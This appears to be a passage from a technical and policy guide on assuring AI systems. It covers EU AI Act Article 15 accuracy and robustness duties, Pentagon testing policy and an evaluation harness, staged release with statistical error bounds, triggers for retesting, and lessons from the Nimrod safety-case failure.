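Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it and, where appropriate, take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act sets no numerical limits. European standards bodies are writing standards to fill in the details, and a system that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

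As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because the standards were behind schedule. Developers should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

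| Document | Force | Robustness | Confidence | Proof or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guidebook | Advice | Compare outputs on original and slightly altered inputs | Users should trust the system as much as it deserves | Tests, with proof as a supplement |
| Department of Defense manual | Required procedures | Test with attacks and unfamiliar data | Users should be able to predict and interpret the system's actions | Tests |
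| EASA guidance | Advice, with specifications proposed | Verify stability across the operating conditions | The system should indicate how reliable its output is | Either |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | State and prove robustness properties | Outside its subject | Proof |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with dates under revision | An "appropriate" level, with measures against attacks | State accuracy and how it was measured | Left open |

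None of these documents makes a proof of robustness a condition of deployment. That is reasonable for now, since verifiers can't handle many of the networks, but a developer can meet the requirements by testing against weak attacks unless the assessor asks how strong they were. The documents also contain little about calibration. EASA's comes closest to requiring it. Under Article 15, a provider could state a system's accuracy without measuring its calibration, much as makers of language models publish accuracy scores without it.

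### Testing at the speed of adoption

The Pentagon's own policy has since put pressure on its testers. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) asked for the latest AI models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The department justifies this on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

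On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software to test any vendor's AI against government benchmarks, including on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the software for the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, had to run automated attacks, simulate failing communications, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Companies had until 24 March to respond. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the request also asked for a definition of a good score that decision makers could act on.

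Such a system would help with some claims much more than others. At 1,000 automated tests a day, 30 days without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.01 percent. If a unit can run only ten realistic exercises a day with human operators, 30 days without a failure would put the rate below only about 1 percent. Under a 30-day deadline, the claim that people will use the system correctly is therefore likely to have the weakest evidence.

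Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon was right to remove outdated barriers but has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of its four pillars but put no office in charge of it and gave it no money. They also think rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because when nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

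The memorandum is right that delay can also cause deaths, and an assessor can include the harm from delay when setting a threshold. But waiving a test doesn't change the failure rate, and it leaves the people who accept the risk without an estimate of it.

### Releasing a system in stages

Laboratory evidence always leaves gaps, so a developer can release a system to a few users under close supervision and relax the supervision as results come in. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne creams to new patients, choosing from a short list, and a physician reviews its work less closely as the number of patients grows:

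| Patients | Physician's review | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | 3.0% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The limits use the 95 percent zero-failure formula from the discussion of random tests and show the risk each relaxation accepts. After 100 clean cases, the true error rate could still be 3 percent, and at that rate about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. This may be acceptable for a cream that causes a rash at worst, but not for a drug that can cause heart failure. For a more dangerous drug, the physician would have to approve many more prescriptions in advance.

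The calculation assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only 80 percent, seeing no errors in 100 patients puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3.7 percent. A sample this small can also miss rare kinds of patient. If 1 percent of patients have a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 include none of them.

Weekly samples are better for detecting deterioration than for proving a very low error rate. Suppose the physician checks 20 cases a week and the error rate rises to 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one error is 64 percent in the first week (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 95 percent within three weeks. A rise to 0.5 percent would probably go unnoticed for months.

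The shuttle could start the same way, with the attendant driving while the detector runs without controlling anything. The developer compares the detector's output with what the attendant did. The detector adds no risk to passengers in this setup, but the handover can't be tested because the attendant is already driving.

### When to test again

An approval applies to a particular system in particular conditions. The manual requires programmes to set criteria for renewed testing after release, and to support automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the shuttle, these events should reopen the case:

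- The developer changes the network's weights. The guidebook notes that every retraining changes a model's performance, by an amount nobody can generally predict. Earlier proofs and failure counts no longer apply.
- The data change, for instance because the shuttle gets a new camera or a new route. The developer needs a fresh random sample from the new source and new reliability diagrams.
- The hardware or number format changes. Rounding may differ on the new processor, so the developer must repeat the comparison with the verified file and recalculate the limit on rounding error.
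- Someone publishes a stronger attack. The developer must rerun the attack tests. Proofs remain valid for the changes they cover, but an attack with stickers may show that they cover the wrong changes.
- Calibration drifts. The developer must find the cause before fitting a new correction, because the drift may come from a faulty camera or a new kind of sign.

A numerical trigger keeps people from explaining away bad results. Suppose a person labels 500 images a month on which the detector's confidence is 0.95. A calibrated detector should be right on about 475. If the rule is to investigate at 465 or fewer, a calibrated detector will trigger an investigation by chance in about 3 percent of months. If accuracy has fallen to 90 percent, the chance of triggering an investigation in a single month is 99 percent.

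Software can also compare recent images with the test images, which requires no labels. This comparison would flag the first snow, but it could miss a fault that changes the detector's outputs while the images look the same, so it can't replace the monthly check.

Frequent updates can prevent evidence from building up. If the developer of the prescribing system replaced its model after every 100 patients, the upper limit on each version's error rate would not fall below 3 percent, even if no version made an error. The developer could argue that a small update leaves most of the behaviour unchanged, but that claim also needs evidence, such as a comparison of the two versions on thousands of stored cases.

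### Do assurance cases become paperwork?

Critics object that people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and can produce a long, tidy document without learning anything about the system's dangers. For example, in 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The contractors had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards they listed unresolved.

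Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of trying to confirm that a system was safe.

Part of this advice is easier to follow in machine learning, because many of the claims are numerical and outsiders can try to refute them. The shuttle's assessor could give an independent team the network and a month to find hidden signs among the 600 images with proofs; finding even one would show that a proof is false. The team could also photograph signs in conditions the developer left out and count how many the monitor flags.

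This works only if the team's findings can stop the release. If managers can waive any claim that fails, the developer has little reason to look for failures, and the case will become the paperwork its critics describe.
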